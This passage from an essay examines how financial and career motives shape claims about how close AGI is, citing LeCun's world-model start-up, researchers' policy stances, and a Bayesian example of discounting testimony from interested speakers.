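People who work at AI companies can gain when others believe AGI is near, because that belief attracts investors, customers and staff. Huang's company, for example, sells AI chips. Academics may gain from the opposite belief, since funding for alternative methods is easier to justify if current methods won't be enough. But those who study AI safety may find it easier to get funding if AGI seems close.

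LeCun also has a large financial stake in the debate. He left Meta in November 2025 and has raised $1.03 billion for AMI, a start-up that builds world models, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. The company will be worth much less if language models turn out to be enough. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was promoting the company at a technology summit in July when he explained why he considers language models a dead end.

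But *Unsocial Intelligence* already lists him among the critics of AGI in 2022, when he worked for Meta, so he didn't adopt this opinion to raise money for AMI. It seems more likely that he started the company because of what he believed. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic may also have joined because they already thought AGI was close. A survey that finds employees of AI companies more confident about AGI therefore doesn't show whether the job changed their beliefs or they took the job because of them.

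Some company researchers also support policies that could cost their employers money. Pachocki and Clark signed the September warning in a personal capacity, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), and its proposals include mandatory reporting and limits on how fast AI capabilities can grow. Such positions could still serve their employers, since strict rules might hurt smaller rivals more, and warnings about extremely powerful AI might also advertise it. But commercial interest doesn't explain much about researchers' views if it can account equally well for calls for faster progress and calls for limits.

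A motive is a good reason to give less weight to someone's word. Suppose an employee with a lot of shares would say that AGI is near 95% of the time if it were true, and 80% of the time if it were false. A listener who starts at 50% should move only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

after hearing the claim. If a speaker with nothing to gain would say it 80% of the time when it was true and 20% when it was false, the listener should move to 80%.

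This calculation applies to claims that people have to take on trust, such as the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported, but not to reasoning that anyone can check. Anthropic benefits from the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but computer programs verified the proof, so nobody has to take the company's word for it. LeCun benefits if people accept his calculation about the four-year-old, but its weaknesses don't depend on his having founded a company.
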